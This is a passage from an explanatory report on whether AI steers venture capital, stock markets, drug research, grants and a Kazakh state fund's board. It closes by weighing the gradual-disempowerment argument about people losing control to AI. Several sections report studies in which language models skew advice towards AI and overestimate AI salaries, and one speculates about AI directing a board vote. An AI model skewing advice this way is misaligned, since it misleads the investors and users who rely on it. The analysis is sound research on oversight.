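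These figures depend on what counts as an AI company. For worldwide funding in 2025, CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) puts AI's share at 48%, and PitchBook puts it at more than half, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts it at only "more than a quarter". NVCA's list of the most valuable startups includes Stripe, which processes payments, and Polymarket, where people bet on future events, in the same AI category as OpenAI. A broader definition makes the share larger, and founders who know that investors want AI have a reason to use the label. AI's share is large in all three estimates, and Bain's figure rose from 7% in 2023.

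### Eleven models asked for advice

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports three experiments that tested whether language models favour AI as a subject. Such a bias might help an AI startup even if its pitch was handwritten. Laurito and colleagues found a preference for AI-written text, which is a separate bias and might help a bakery that used AI to write its pitch.

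The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, without web search. In the first experiment, each model answered 100 questions about investments, startups, careers and fields of study. A typical question was "What are the top 5 startup sectors right now?" None of the questions mentioned AI. The researchers counted how many lists included an item that explicitly mentioned AI or a related term, such as machine learning, and recorded the rank of the highest one.

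| Subject | Lists that included AI | Average position when included |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | 99% | 1.0 |
| Fields of study and skills | 99% | 1.1 |
| Careers | 61% | 1.7 |
| Investments | 41% | 1.3 |
| All | 75% | 1.2 |

The investment figure is lower partly because two fifths of the questions were about asset classes and portfolio strategies, which invite answers such as bonds or index funds. If AI never came up in those answers, it must have appeared in about 69% of the other investment lists. The startup figure may overstate how strongly the models favor AI, because an idea such as "AI-powered bookkeeping" counts as AI even though the business is mainly about bookkeeping.

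Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists. A model that names AI as the top startup sector may be describing where the money is going. The wording probably matters too, because every question asked for the best or most promising options at present. The researchers cite other work in which such wording made models recommend AI more often.

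The second experiment tested for bias using questions with known answers. It took 2,004 American visa applications for skilled workers, half of them for AI jobs, and matched the AI jobs with other jobs in the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. Each model then estimated the salaries. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. All 11 models showed a gap in the same direction, ranging from 4.6 to 18.9 percentage points.

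The researchers then took 495 matched pairs and swapped the job titles, leaving the other details unchanged. An AI title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2%. In the records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matches, so the models overestimated the relative pay of AI jobs by about 7% (1.102 / 1.027).

This is good evidence that an AI title changes a model's answer, but weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. The recorded figure is the prevailing wage, the standard pay for an occupation in an area, and employers may pay more than that. If they pay AI specialists further above the standard rate than other staff, some of what looks like exaggeration is accurate. Swapping a whole title can also change more than the reference to AI, as Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge. For example, one title may suggest a more senior or specialised job.

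The third experiment compared AI with closely related subjects, such as computer science and cybersecurity. Given details such as the subject, the size of the college and the previous year's number, the models estimated how many degrees and certificates American college programmes awarded in a year. Relative to the actual numbers, their estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for similar programmes in the related subjects. The gap therefore wasn't just a bias towards technology in general.

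The margin of error is wide, from 13% to 46%. Among programmes with a record from the previous year, the gap was only 15%, which suggests that the models overestimated AI most when there was no such record. If so, the result could matter for startups, which also have little history.

### From advice to investments

Venture firms usually ask a chatbot to score or summarize a particular company, and rarely ask it to name five good sectors. None of the three experiments tested such scores or summaries. Still, even a modest bias in scores could have a large effect when a firm rejects nearly every company it considers.

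Suppose 43% of applicants are AI companies, no better or worse than the rest, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve. A model raises the AI companies' scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the usual differences between companies. If partners see only the top 5% of applicants, about 56% of their shortlist will be AI companies. If several firms' models share this bias, companies pushed off one firm's shortlist won't be helped by applying to the others.

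If screening tools were directing money towards AI on a large scale, AI's share of deals should rise as more firms adopt the tools. NVCA's figures show no such rise between 2025 and the first half of 2026. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because the mix of companies looking for money may have changed. AI's share of deals is still more relevant than its share of money invested, which a few very large deals dominate.

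Few researchers have directly studied which sectors language models favor when giving investment advice. Trabelsi and colleagues cite studies in which models recommended riskier portfolios, reinforced investors' existing biases and kept suggesting the same type of asset to very different people. They say none of these studies tested, against real outcomes, whether models rate AI higher than comparable alternatives. Funds that let a model choose investments, such as QuantumLight, could provide evidence from real investments if they disclosed which companies the model rejected.

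Predictive models trained on past startups could also favour AI because AI companies have recently been quicker to raise a second round. Among American companies that raised their first round in 2025, 12.1% of AI companies had raised a second by the end of June 2026, compared with 6.9% of the others. A model trained to predict the next round would learn to rate AI companies more highly, and its predictions would hold as long as investors kept favouring them. Such a model can strengthen an existing AI boom but can't start one.

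Language models may have come to favor AI in a similar way. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that public discussion links AI with growth and innovation, and that models learn the association from their training text. They warn that this could turn passing enthusiasm into a stable default. The influence on funding may therefore be greater later, if investors begin to doubt AI but models trained on text from the boom keep recommending it.

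### Other reasons for the boom

Language models can't have started the rise in AI's share of venture money. The share had already grown from 15% in 2016 to 36% in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. It then rose faster, by about ten percentage points a year until 2025. AI tools could have caused this by influencing investors, but it could equally have happened because language models were a product worth investing in.

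Expected profit is the simplest explanation for why money flows to AI. By early October 2025, AI companies accounted for 40% of that year's exit value, according to Fortune (2025). Many of them had probably raised money in years when AI received between 15% and 36% of venture funding, so AI's share of exit value seems to have exceeded its share of investment. The comparison is rough, because a few large listings can dominate a year's exits and because share prices in 2025 reflected the same enthusiasm as venture funding. It also doesn't show whether the much larger investments of 2026 will pay off. NVCA warns that even if AI succeeds, most of the returns will come from a few winners, leaving many investors with companies they bought at high prices.

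AI is also expensive to build. A company that trains large models needs enormous amounts of computing power, while a software startup mostly pays salaries. One $30 billion round equals more than 4,000 deals of $7.1 million, the 2025 average for rounds below $100 million. J.P. Morgan's Ginger Chambless, writing in the NVCA report, compares investment in the leading AI companies to private infrastructure finance. AI's share of the money therefore partly reflects this expense, just as a country building one nuclear power station might spend most of its energy budget on it without preferring nuclear power to other sources.

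Competition among investors pushes prices up. The median AI company raising a Series A round in the first half of 2026 was valued at $83 million before the new money, compared with $44 million for other companies. NVCA says that the highest reported valuations can intensify competition for shares in the most sought-after AI companies. Nisha Dua, who runs a small venture firm, says in the same report that limited partners are investing where money is already going because they expect the best returns there. Her firm benefits if people believe the big funds all make the same choices, but the herding that researchers found in China suggests the concern is reasonable.

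The size of venture funds also pushes money towards AI, because large funds need large deals and AI offers them. Funds of at least $500 million raised 78.1% of new venture capital in the first nine months of 2026, according to NVCA. A $1 billion fund would need about 140 deals of $7.1 million to invest all its money, too many for a few partners to supervise.

Some of the money comes from companies that sell to the startups they fund, an arrangement known as circular financing. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends $8 billion of it on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker has bought $10 billion of shares for a net cost of $5 billion, but venture statistics still record the full $10 billion. It can therefore pay a share price that would be too high for an ordinary investor, though this advantage disappears if it could have sold the same chips to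 someone else. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

It is unclear how much of the boom depends on such deals. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that cloud companies tie their investments to long-term contracts for their services. It also reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, invested more than $40 billion in AI companies in the first four months of 2026. Even if all of that money had gone to American startups, it would be only about 11% of what they raised for AI in the first half of the year.

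Huxiu gives a much higher figure, 87.9%, for corporate investors' share of American AI deal value. That figure probably counts the full value of every deal they joined, however little they contributed.

Government policy has helped some AI companies more than others. NVCA describes faster defence purchasing and closer ties between the Department of Defense and startups that make AI and autonomous systems. Anduril, a military technology company, raised one of the seven American rounds of at least $1 billion in the second quarter. The administration has also favoured voluntary coordination over licensing for AI. But AI's share rose almost every year from 2016, under three presidents with different policies, so policy is unlikely to be the main cause.

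### How to tell the explanations apart

A partner may expect AI to be profitable because rivals are buying it, because its sales are growing, because a chatbot's output suggested it would be, or for several of these reasons at once. Yearly totals can't separate these explanations, but each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What should follow if it matters |
|---|---|
| Expected profit | AI companies eventually return more per dollar than others funded at the same time |
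| Competition among investors | Firms pay more for similar companies when rivals have just invested in AI |
| Circular financing | AI's share falls sharply once deals tied to purchases are left out |
| Government policy | Funding rises after a policy change, mostly for the companies it affects |
| Advice from AI tools | Firms that use the tools choose more AI companies from the same candidates |

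An experiment could test the last prediction. Researchers would ask investors to assess the same startups, giving only some of the investors a language model's advice. They would also write two versions of each pitch, one that calls the product machine learning and one that calls it statistical software, and show each investor only one. The test works best for companies that could honestly use either description.

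Suppose, hypothetically, that unassisted investors want to meet 30% of companies with the AI label and 22% of the same companies without it, a preference of eight percentage points for the label. If assisted investors choose 36% and 20%, their preference is 16 points, so the advice has added eight. A study would need about 3,800 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting that eight-point increase, and more if each investor made many of them. Lane and colleagues' experiment with MIT Solve shows that such a study is practical, at least for screening.

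The experiment would show whether advice changes choices, but not whether it makes them worse. If the tools led investors to choose more AI companies and those companies did better than the ones they replaced, the advice would have corrected a mistake.

Researchers could also use investors' own records, especially when a firm replaces one language model with another. The partners and their opinions stay the same, while the models may differ in how strongly they favour AI, as they did in the salary test. If the firm scored the same applicants with both models, it could see how many AI companies made the shortlist because of the choice of model. Comparing firms that use AI tools with firms that don't would be misleading, because investors who are enthusiastic about AI are probably more likely both to use the tools and to fund AI companies.

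## Do algorithms also steer company research, public grants and stock markets?

Algorithms influence all three, but people still make the final decision in the documented cases. The drug company Sanofi has an AI agent that recommends which drugs to develop further, American officials used ChatGPT to help cancel humanities grants, and Kazakhstan's state investment fund has given an AI system a seat on its board. These sources of funding matter because venture capital provides a small part of the money behind technology. The best measurements of algorithms' influence come from stock markets.

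| Channel | What the algorithm does | Who can overrule it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock markets | Supplies data, reads company reports, forecasts | Analysts and fund managers, though no one of them sets the price | Better short-term forecasts, worse long-term ones; companies change their wording |
| Sanofi's drug development | Recommends which drugs to advance or halt | The committee | None known |
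| US humanities grants | Labelled grants for cancellation | Officials, and later a court | Over 1,400 cancellations, with ChatGPT's share unclear |
| Kazakhstan's state fund | Prepares analysis and has one of eight board votes | The other directors and the government | None known |

### How a share price affects what a company builds

Most share trading gives a company no money, because one investor is buying from another. The share price still affects what the company can build. When the price is high, the company can raise the same sum by selling fewer new shares. Managers' pay often depends on the price too, and if it falls after an announcement, managers may see this as a sign that investors know something they don't.

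Suppose a company has 10 million shares and a business worth $500 million. It wants to raise $100 million for a plant that will be worth $130 million. At the fair price of $50, it sells 2 million new shares. The existing owners then hold 10/12 of a company worth $630 million, or $525 million, so they gain from building the plant. If investors underrate the business and the price is only $25, the company must sell 4 million shares. The existing owners would then hold 10/14 of the company, or $450 million, so they are better off without the plant even though it is worth more than it costs.

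Investors' mistakes about the distant future can therefore stop projects that take a long time to pay off. *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment* supports this with evidence from regulatory filings, using their text to measure how long each company's projects take to pay off. When investors' long-term information improves, companies with long-term projects invest more. Better short-term information does the same for companies with short-term projects. Both effects are larger when managers focus on the current share price.

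### More data about the next quarter

Alternative data are facts about a company from outside its accounts, such as card payments or satellite images of car parks. Most are about the near future. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2024) show in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* how such data can make long-term forecasts worse.

Suppose an equity analyst, who studies companies for investors, has ten hours for each company. She splits them evenly between forecasting next quarter's sales and forecasting the next five years, because an hour on either is equally useful. Data on card purchases then make her short-term work twice as productive, so she spends eight hours on the next quarter and two on the next five years. Her short-term forecasts improve and her long-term ones get worse, even though she is using her time sensibly. Dessaint and colleagues found this pattern in analysts'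 actual forecasts.

Long-term information matters more than short-term information for allocating resources, according to socialscience.international's *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?*. For example, if share prices accurately reflect the risk from climate change, money moves faster out of the industries most exposed to it.

Together, the findings on forecasts and company investment suggest that cheap short-term data could push companies towards projects that pay off sooner. This is an inference from two separate results, and nobody appears to have traced the effect all the way from a new dataset to a company's investment decisions. The effect would resemble what Bonelli found in venture capital, where investors moved towards the companies that their data helped them judge.

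The problem comes from what the data cover, so AI could also reduce it. A tool that made long-term research easier, perhaps by reading patents and scientific papers, would lead analysts to look further ahead again. Prices could still be misleading if many algorithms made the same mistake, as the language models did in Ross and colleagues' simulated market.

The amount of money in AI-led funds would be a poor measure of this influence, because a human analyst who relies on card data also helps to move share prices, even though no algorithm manages the money.

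### Company reports written for machines

Companies have noticed that software reads their reports. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) estimated each company's machine readership from automated downloads of its filings and how many of its shares belong to investors with AI capabilities. Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and used fewer words that algorithms score as negative.

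A company might use fewer negative words simply because business is good. To rule this out, Cao and colleagues compared two groups of words. The first was a list of negative financial words that Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published in 2011, which investors' software could count from then on. The second was other words that older dictionaries, meant for human readers, class as negative. Good business should have made both groups rarer, but companies with many machine readers avoided the words on the 2011 list in particular. Cao and colleagues also studied the release of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018.

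Managers of companies with many machine readers also spoke differently on calls with investors, where software that rates emotion in voices scored them as more positive and excited.

The effect on wording was stronger at companies with more to gain from it, such as those that need outside finance, whose plans also depend most on the share price. But the study measures how companies write, so it doesn't show whether they build anything different. A company that replaces "losses" with "headwinds" may still close the same factory. The more serious risk is that investors' software becomes worse at telling good companies from bad ones, and Cao and colleagues warn that the feedback could lead to manipulation and collusion.

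### An AI agent in the drug committee

Managers decide what their companies research, and a few have started to consult an AI system first. Sanofi's agent, Plai, draws on more than a billion data points from across the company. It predicts what a drug programme will cost, how quickly a clinical trial will recruit patients and how likely the drug is to succeed. According to Sanofi's *AI Across the R&D Value Chain* (2026), the company uses Plai in every meeting where it decides whether a drug moves to the next stage. Plai recommends speeding up the strongest candidates and halting those with a low chance of success or too much competition.

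Sanofi says that people are always involved, and its head of research strategy concedes that Plai isn't always right. But Paul Hudson, then Sanofi's chief executive, wrote in Fortune in February 2026 that the meetings begin with Plai's assessment. This order may give Plai more influence than an ordinary adviser. In the MIT Solve experiment, people agreed with a model's recommendations much more often once they had seen them.

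Plai's recommendations also depend on the criteria it uses to rank drugs. Suppose a final trial costs $300 million. One drug acts on a well-understood target, has a 50% chance of success and would be worth $1 billion if it succeeded. Another tries an untested mechanism, has a 15% chance and would be worth $4 billion. After the cost of the trial, the familiar drug is worth $200 million on average and the unfamiliar one $300 million. The familiar drug therefore ranks first by chance of success but second by expected profit. Plai uses both medical need and the chance of success, so the weight given to each could decide which drug gets the trial. If the committee halts the unfamiliar drug, there will be no trial result to show whether the 15% estimate was too low.

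Hudson also told McKinsey Quarterly that when Sanofi develops a forecasting algorithm with a partner, it wants all the players to be able to use it. Sharing the algorithm could spread a good tool, but it could also lead several drug companies to abandon the same promising idea.

No published figures show whether Plai has improved Sanofi's choices. In February 2026 the company's board decided not to renew Hudson's mandate, according to BioCentury, and the head of research left later in the year. Analysts at Leerink Partners, quoted by BioSpace, linked that departure partly to "recent R&D disappointments". These events are weak evidence against Plai, because drugs take about a decade to develop and most drugs in late trials predate it.

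### When a research tool influences the subject

Sanofi also uses AI to design molecules for targets that its scientists have chosen, which is carrying out research rather than choosing what to research. Using AI to find new targets comes closer to steering, because it gives the company new projects it could fund. Hudson says that AI helped Sanofi find ten new targets in one year.

A tool that only does research can still influence which subjects get studied if it works better on some than on others. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, a 2024 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026. They used a language model to identify the papers that used AI among 41.3 million published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

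To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered. The typical batch of AI papers covered 4.63% less than the typical batch of other papers, and the gap appeared in all six fields.

Individual scientists still had good reasons to use AI. Those who did published about three times as many papers, received nearly five times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Some of this difference may come from which scientists adopt AI, but the advantage in papers and citations remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers.

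The availability of data influenced which topics attracted AI, while funding priorities had almost no effect. Scientists seem to have moved towards subjects with plenty of data because their tools worked there, without any funder or algorithm choosing those subjects for them.

The result compares AI papers, which made up only 0.75% of the total, with other papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has become 4.63% narrower. AI papers may also lie closer together partly because they all describe similar methods. Most of the evidence comes from older kinds of machine learning. Language models can work with subjects that have few tidy datasets, and the data on them are still preliminary.

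*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) even finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, especially when researchers adapt AI closely to their field. The two results are compatible because a hundred biologists could each combine AI with protein data in a new way, and each paper would be novel even though all of them are about proteins.

### A yes-or-no question for 1,162 grants

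Governments have used AI to decide which grants to cancel. In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an American agency that funds scholars, museums and libraries, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. This was the largest mass termination in the agency's history, according to the federal court ruling on the case, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026).

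Court exhibits published by ACLS, a federation of scholarly societies that sued, show how officials chose the grants. Justin Fox, of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), gave ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT had to answer yes or no and give a reason in fewer than 120 characters. DOGE staff acknowledged that they hadn't read the applications, CBS News reported.

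The cancelled grants included $350,000 for a museum's new heating and air conditioning, according to Fortune. Officials using ChatGPT also labelled an anthology of stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union as DEI, according to PBS.

A better model might have avoided some of these labels, but even one that answered the question perfectly would have flagged any grant with the slightest connection to diversity, however good the project. Fox chose that standard, so he had much of the real authority over the result.

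It is hard to tell how many of the cancellations resulted from ChatGPT's use. Its spreadsheet covers at least 238 fewer grants than the NEH cancelled, so it can't explain them all. Fox also searched for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and he labelled as DEI every grant that NEH staff had flagged only as at risk of promoting it. The agency's experts had little say. Two senior NEH officials had drawn up a list of grants to keep, but the agency's chief information officer later wrote to grant holders that staff like him hadn't realised the cancellations were happening.

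The government argued in court that if anyone had singled out particular viewpoints, it was ChatGPT. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this in May 2026, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She found that the DOGE officials had no legal authority to end the grants and barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. Courts can overrule such decisions, but this ruling took 13 months, long enough for a project to lose its staff.

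Much simpler software can do similar damage. American agencies relied heavily on keyword searches when they cancelled grants to University of California researchers, according to court documents described in the University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding*. The National Science Foundation (NSF) took its keywords, such as "historically", "institutional" and "traumatic", from a senator's report. A search for "traumatic" would also find a study of traumatic brain injury, which a language model can distinguish from the intended targets if instructed to.

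### Sorting, checking and the final say

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, uses AI software to give each grant application a "fingerprint" of scientific terms. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), staff use these fingerprints to sort applications into categories and match them with suitable reviewers. The software therefore influences who judges an application, although it doesn't judge the application itself. An unusual project may suffer if its terms match it with reviewers from a field where most people dislike its method.

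The US Labor Department uses an AI tool to compare grant holders' progress reports with what they promised. Agency documents describe its findings as advisory, according to FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants*. White House budget director Russell Vought told Congress in June 2026 that his office was working on technology, including AI, to help it see whether grants fit the president's agenda. He said agency officials would still make the decisions. He also said that no such tool had flagged any grants yet and that he didn't think the government had awarded a contract.

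How much such a tool matters depends on who acts on its flags. Scientists from outside the government do most of the reviewing at NIH. The directors of its institutes and centres, only one of whom is a political appointee, have given final approval, but an executive order now gives political appointees the final say, according to the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service. A political appointee with a list of flagged grants could override hundreds of reviewers much faster than one who had to read the applications.

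Applicants use AI as well. Times Higher Education's *AI helped researchers win NIH grants. Will science suffer?* (2026) reports on an analysis of thousands of NIH and NSF applications, including some rejected ones. If AI makes weak and strong applications sound alike, reviewers have a harder time telling them apart, much as investors do with AI-written pitches.

### Leaving some grants to chance

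A partial lottery is one way to fund projects that both reviewers and models overlook. Reviewers fund the clearly excellent applications, reject the clearly weak ones and draw lots among the rest. The researchers in *TASTE* often disagreed at first, so decisions about middling applications may already depend a good deal on who reviews them.

Suppose a funder has 100 applications and money for 20. Reviewers agree that ten are excellent and 50 are weak, which leaves ten grants for the 40 in the middle. An unusual project ranked 35th would get nothing if the funder followed the ranking, but would have a 25% chance if the funder held a lottery among those 40.

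Drawing lots within the middle group gives up whatever the ranking could predict about which projects will succeed. If the ten highest-ranked projects in that group would succeed 22% of the time, and the whole group 20%, funding ten by lottery would produce 0.2 fewer successes per round on average. But because chance alone separates the winners from the losers, a later difference between them shows what the money achieved, which no ranking can show. The funder also learns how projects that its reviewers or model would have rejected turn out. With ten winners a round, a clear answer would take years.

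A lottery also gives applicants less reason to write for a scoring model, because a higher score doesn't help once an application is in the draw. But it can't help an idea that reviewers rate as clearly weak, and a funder that uses a model for that first screening would still miss good ideas that the model tends to underrate.

### One vote out of eight in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, a state fund that owns many of Kazakhstan's largest energy, mining and transport companies, elected an AI system called SKAI to its board on 26 September 2025. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights, a more formal role than any venture firm's advisory chatbot has. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and analyses the board's decisions since 2008.

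By law, the board votes on the price of new shares in the fund, on borrowing worth 1% or more of its equity, and on buying or selling stakes of 10% or more in other companies, according to Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*. These decisions can determine whether a country builds a railway or a gas plant.

A single vote rarely changes the board's decision. According to Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, the board had eight members at the end of 2025, including SKAI, and decides by simple majority. If all eight vote, and leaving aside any casting vote, SKAI changes the outcome only when exactly four of the other seven are in favour. This would happen 27% of the time if each of the seven independently had a 50% chance of supporting a proposal, and about 2% of the time if each had a 90% chance.

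SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held in 2025 after its election. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes the first of these, at which SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year. The account mentions no vote.

It is unclear whether SKAI's vote is valid. Ospanov, a lawyer, points out that Kazakhstan's company law allows only a natural person to be a director and forbids directors to delegate their duties. The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee ballot, and someone has to sign SKAI's ballot. People also set SKAI's instructions, which the media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko, quoted by Fergana News, expects to remain secret. Whoever writes those instructions could control a vote without sitting on the board.

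SKAI probably has more influence through the analysis that directors read before they vote. The fund wants up to 70% of decisions to have AI support within two years, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*. AI support could mean anything from a summary to a draft decision. The past decisions that SKAI analyses may also be poor examples to follow. In December 2026, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency", according to Smolina (2026) in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*. If SKAI treats the board's past decisions as good examples, it could repeat the habits Tokayev wants to end.

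Tokayev appointed a new chief executive that month, after investigators detained the previous one on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. He also gave officials a month to propose reforms. The government is the fund's only shareholder and chooses its directors, so it can remove SKAI at any time.

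## Is this the loss of human influence that gradual disempowerment describes?

So far, this is only partly the loss of human influence that gradual disempowerment describes. Models do much of the filtering at some venture firms, and partners have good reasons to rely on them more each year. But people own the money, make almost all of the final choices and can still take back most of the work they have handed over. There is also evidence that a few people hold a growing share of the power over investment, which is a different problem from people losing that power to AI.

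### The argument in four premises

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper from January 2025. They think people could permanently lose influence over society even if every AI system does what its operators ask. The argument rests on four premises, each of which has a version for capital allocation:

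1. **Institutions serve people partly because they need them.** Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Investors likewise need people to judge companies, work in them and buy from them.
2. **AI replaces that participation.** In investment, models take over finding, filtering and eventually choosing companies.
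3. **Competition rewards the replacement.** Companies and countries that keep people in roles that machines fill better fall behind. A venture firm that insists on human judgement would lose deals, and then the limited partners who supply its money.
4. **Influence lost in one area weakens people in others.** The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Investors could fund technologies that make workers less necessary, and workers whom nobody needs have less political power.

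Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can't secure even their basic needs or freedoms.

The paper deals with the economy, culture and the state as a whole, and has little about investment. Kulveit and colleagues warn in one passage that "financial markets might move too quickly for human participants to engage with them". They also suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of major corporate decisions these systems primarily make.

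Zvi Mowshowitz makes a stronger claim in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects gradual disempowerment by default, even if developers solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers and users want. He also thinks people would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long.

### Do models make the choice?

At almost every firm that Hellmann and colleagues studied, only people vote on investments, but models influence which companies come to a vote. It is hard to say how much control people have lost as a result, because people can rely on a model without losing control to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, similarly treats deference to AI as neither a problem in itself nor a sure sign of disempowerment.

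An investor who follows a model because it finds the kind of company she wants is using it as a tool. But she has lost influence if she would reject its choices once she understood them, or if she could no longer choose without it.

People can lose influence by relying on a model, even if the model never changes. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a system that only gives advice gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose partners carefully check half of a model's recommendations, and a careful check catches any mistake. The model does well, so each year they check a fifth fewer than the year before. After ten years they check about 5%, and the chance that a mistaken recommendation gets past them has risen from 50% to about 95%. A safety test at purchase would have missed this, because the danger depends on how the partners behave later.

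### Does the money go where people want it to?

The answer depends on whose influence is meant. Partners and limited partners mainly want profit, while the public may care more about useful medicines or secure jobs. These aims conflicted long before anyone used a screening model, and Acemoglu's estimate that firms automate too much doesn't involve such models. To show that AI has taken influence away from people, one would therefore need evidence not only that innovation is going in an undesirable direction, but also that models changed the direction and that the people in charge of the money didn't want the change.

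Bonelli's finding that venture firms moved towards familiar businesses after adopting models is some evidence that models changed the direction of technology. But partners who wanted fewer failures may have been content with fewer major successes. Trabelsi and colleagues found that language models are biased towards AI. This would be a clearer case of lost human influence if it affected investments, since investors presumably didn't ask for the bias, but nobody has shown that it affects them.

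Capital allocation could contribute to gradual disempowerment most directly through the products it funds, even if people made every investment decision. American investors put about 83% of their venture money into AI in the first nine months of 2026, and if those companies succeed, their products will probably replace some human work. Equally, a fund run by a model could back tools that make workers more valuable.

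*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. Investors can at least reduce funding, as they did when American venture investment in AI fell by 41% between 2021 and 2023. But ChatGPT came out during that slump, so a fall in venture funding doesn't necessarily stop progress.

### Does competition punish firms that keep people in charge?

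Venture firms face some pressure to automate, but there is no good evidence that it is strong enough to force people out. Hellmann and colleagues heard that slower firms miss fast-moving deals. Limited partners want fund managers to use AI, but many also want people to be accountable for the investments. No published comparison of returns shows that the most automated venture firms earn more than the rest.

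Higher returns alone would take a very long time to displace funds led by people. Suppose highly automated funds manage 1% of all venture capital and earn 12% a year, while other funds earn 10%. If every fund reinvests its profits and nobody moves money between them, the automated funds' share grows to only 1.7% after 30 years.

Automated funds would grow quickly only if limited partners, such as pension funds and endowments, moved money into them. Competition in venture capital therefore works largely through these investors' decisions, and their managers can refuse to move the money. Refusing would be difficult if the automated funds earned more, because a pension fund's managers would have to justify the lower returns to its members.

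Competition could also reduce people's influence without removing anyone from a committee. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI working alone. A venture firm whose partners approve nearly everything on a model's shortlist might outperform one whose partners judge deals for themselves. If other firms copied it, counting the people on investment committees wouldn't reveal their loss of influence.

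### Can people take the power back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. People could keep formal authority despite such a loss, so a committee's right to vote doesn't prove that it could change course.

By this standard, venture firms are far from permanent disempowerment, but some changes would be much harder to undo than others.

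| What people might want to undo | How they could do it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A model's ranking | Partners change the pass mark or switch the model off | They need people who can screen companies without it |
| A firm's reliance on models | Limited partners stay out of its next fund | The current fund typically runs for ten years |
| An investment | The firm sells its shares or stays out of later rounds | Buyers may be scarce, and the company has already spent the money |
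| A loss of skill | Firms hire and train analysts again | Training takes years and needs experienced teachers |
| A technology in wide use | Governments tax, restrict or ban it | Other companies and countries may depend on it |

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how a reversible decision to delegate work to AI could become permanent. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more. People then lose the ability to do the work, which leaves them unable to challenge the AI's decisions.

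Parts of this sequence are visible in venture capital, where many firms are cutting the junior jobs in which people learn to screen companies. The last steps are less convincing. People who lack practice find it harder to challenge a model, but a firm can rebuild its skills as long as it can hire people who still have them. The danger is greater if most firms cut these jobs at the same time, because there may then be few such people left.

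### People still own the capital

The main objection to the argument is probably the one Tom Davidson raises in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if nobody earns a wage, he says, people will still own companies and other assets, and capable AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do, competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

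Limited partners in venture capital already leave investment decisions to general partners. Replacing a general partner with a loyal and more capable AI wouldn't obviously leave a limited partner with less control. It might even get her more of what she wants, since Lyonnet and Stern found that French investors often chose poorly. Davidson argues more generally that refusing to hand decisions to an AI that is well aligned with people could be a grave mistake.

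Davidson still expects the process to concentrate power in a few hands, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. But he doubts that those few would lose power too. The leading countries and AI companies answer to perhaps dozens of people, who could ask a truthful AI where events were heading and then agree to change course. In notes he calls very rough, he guesses that if developers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all people is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

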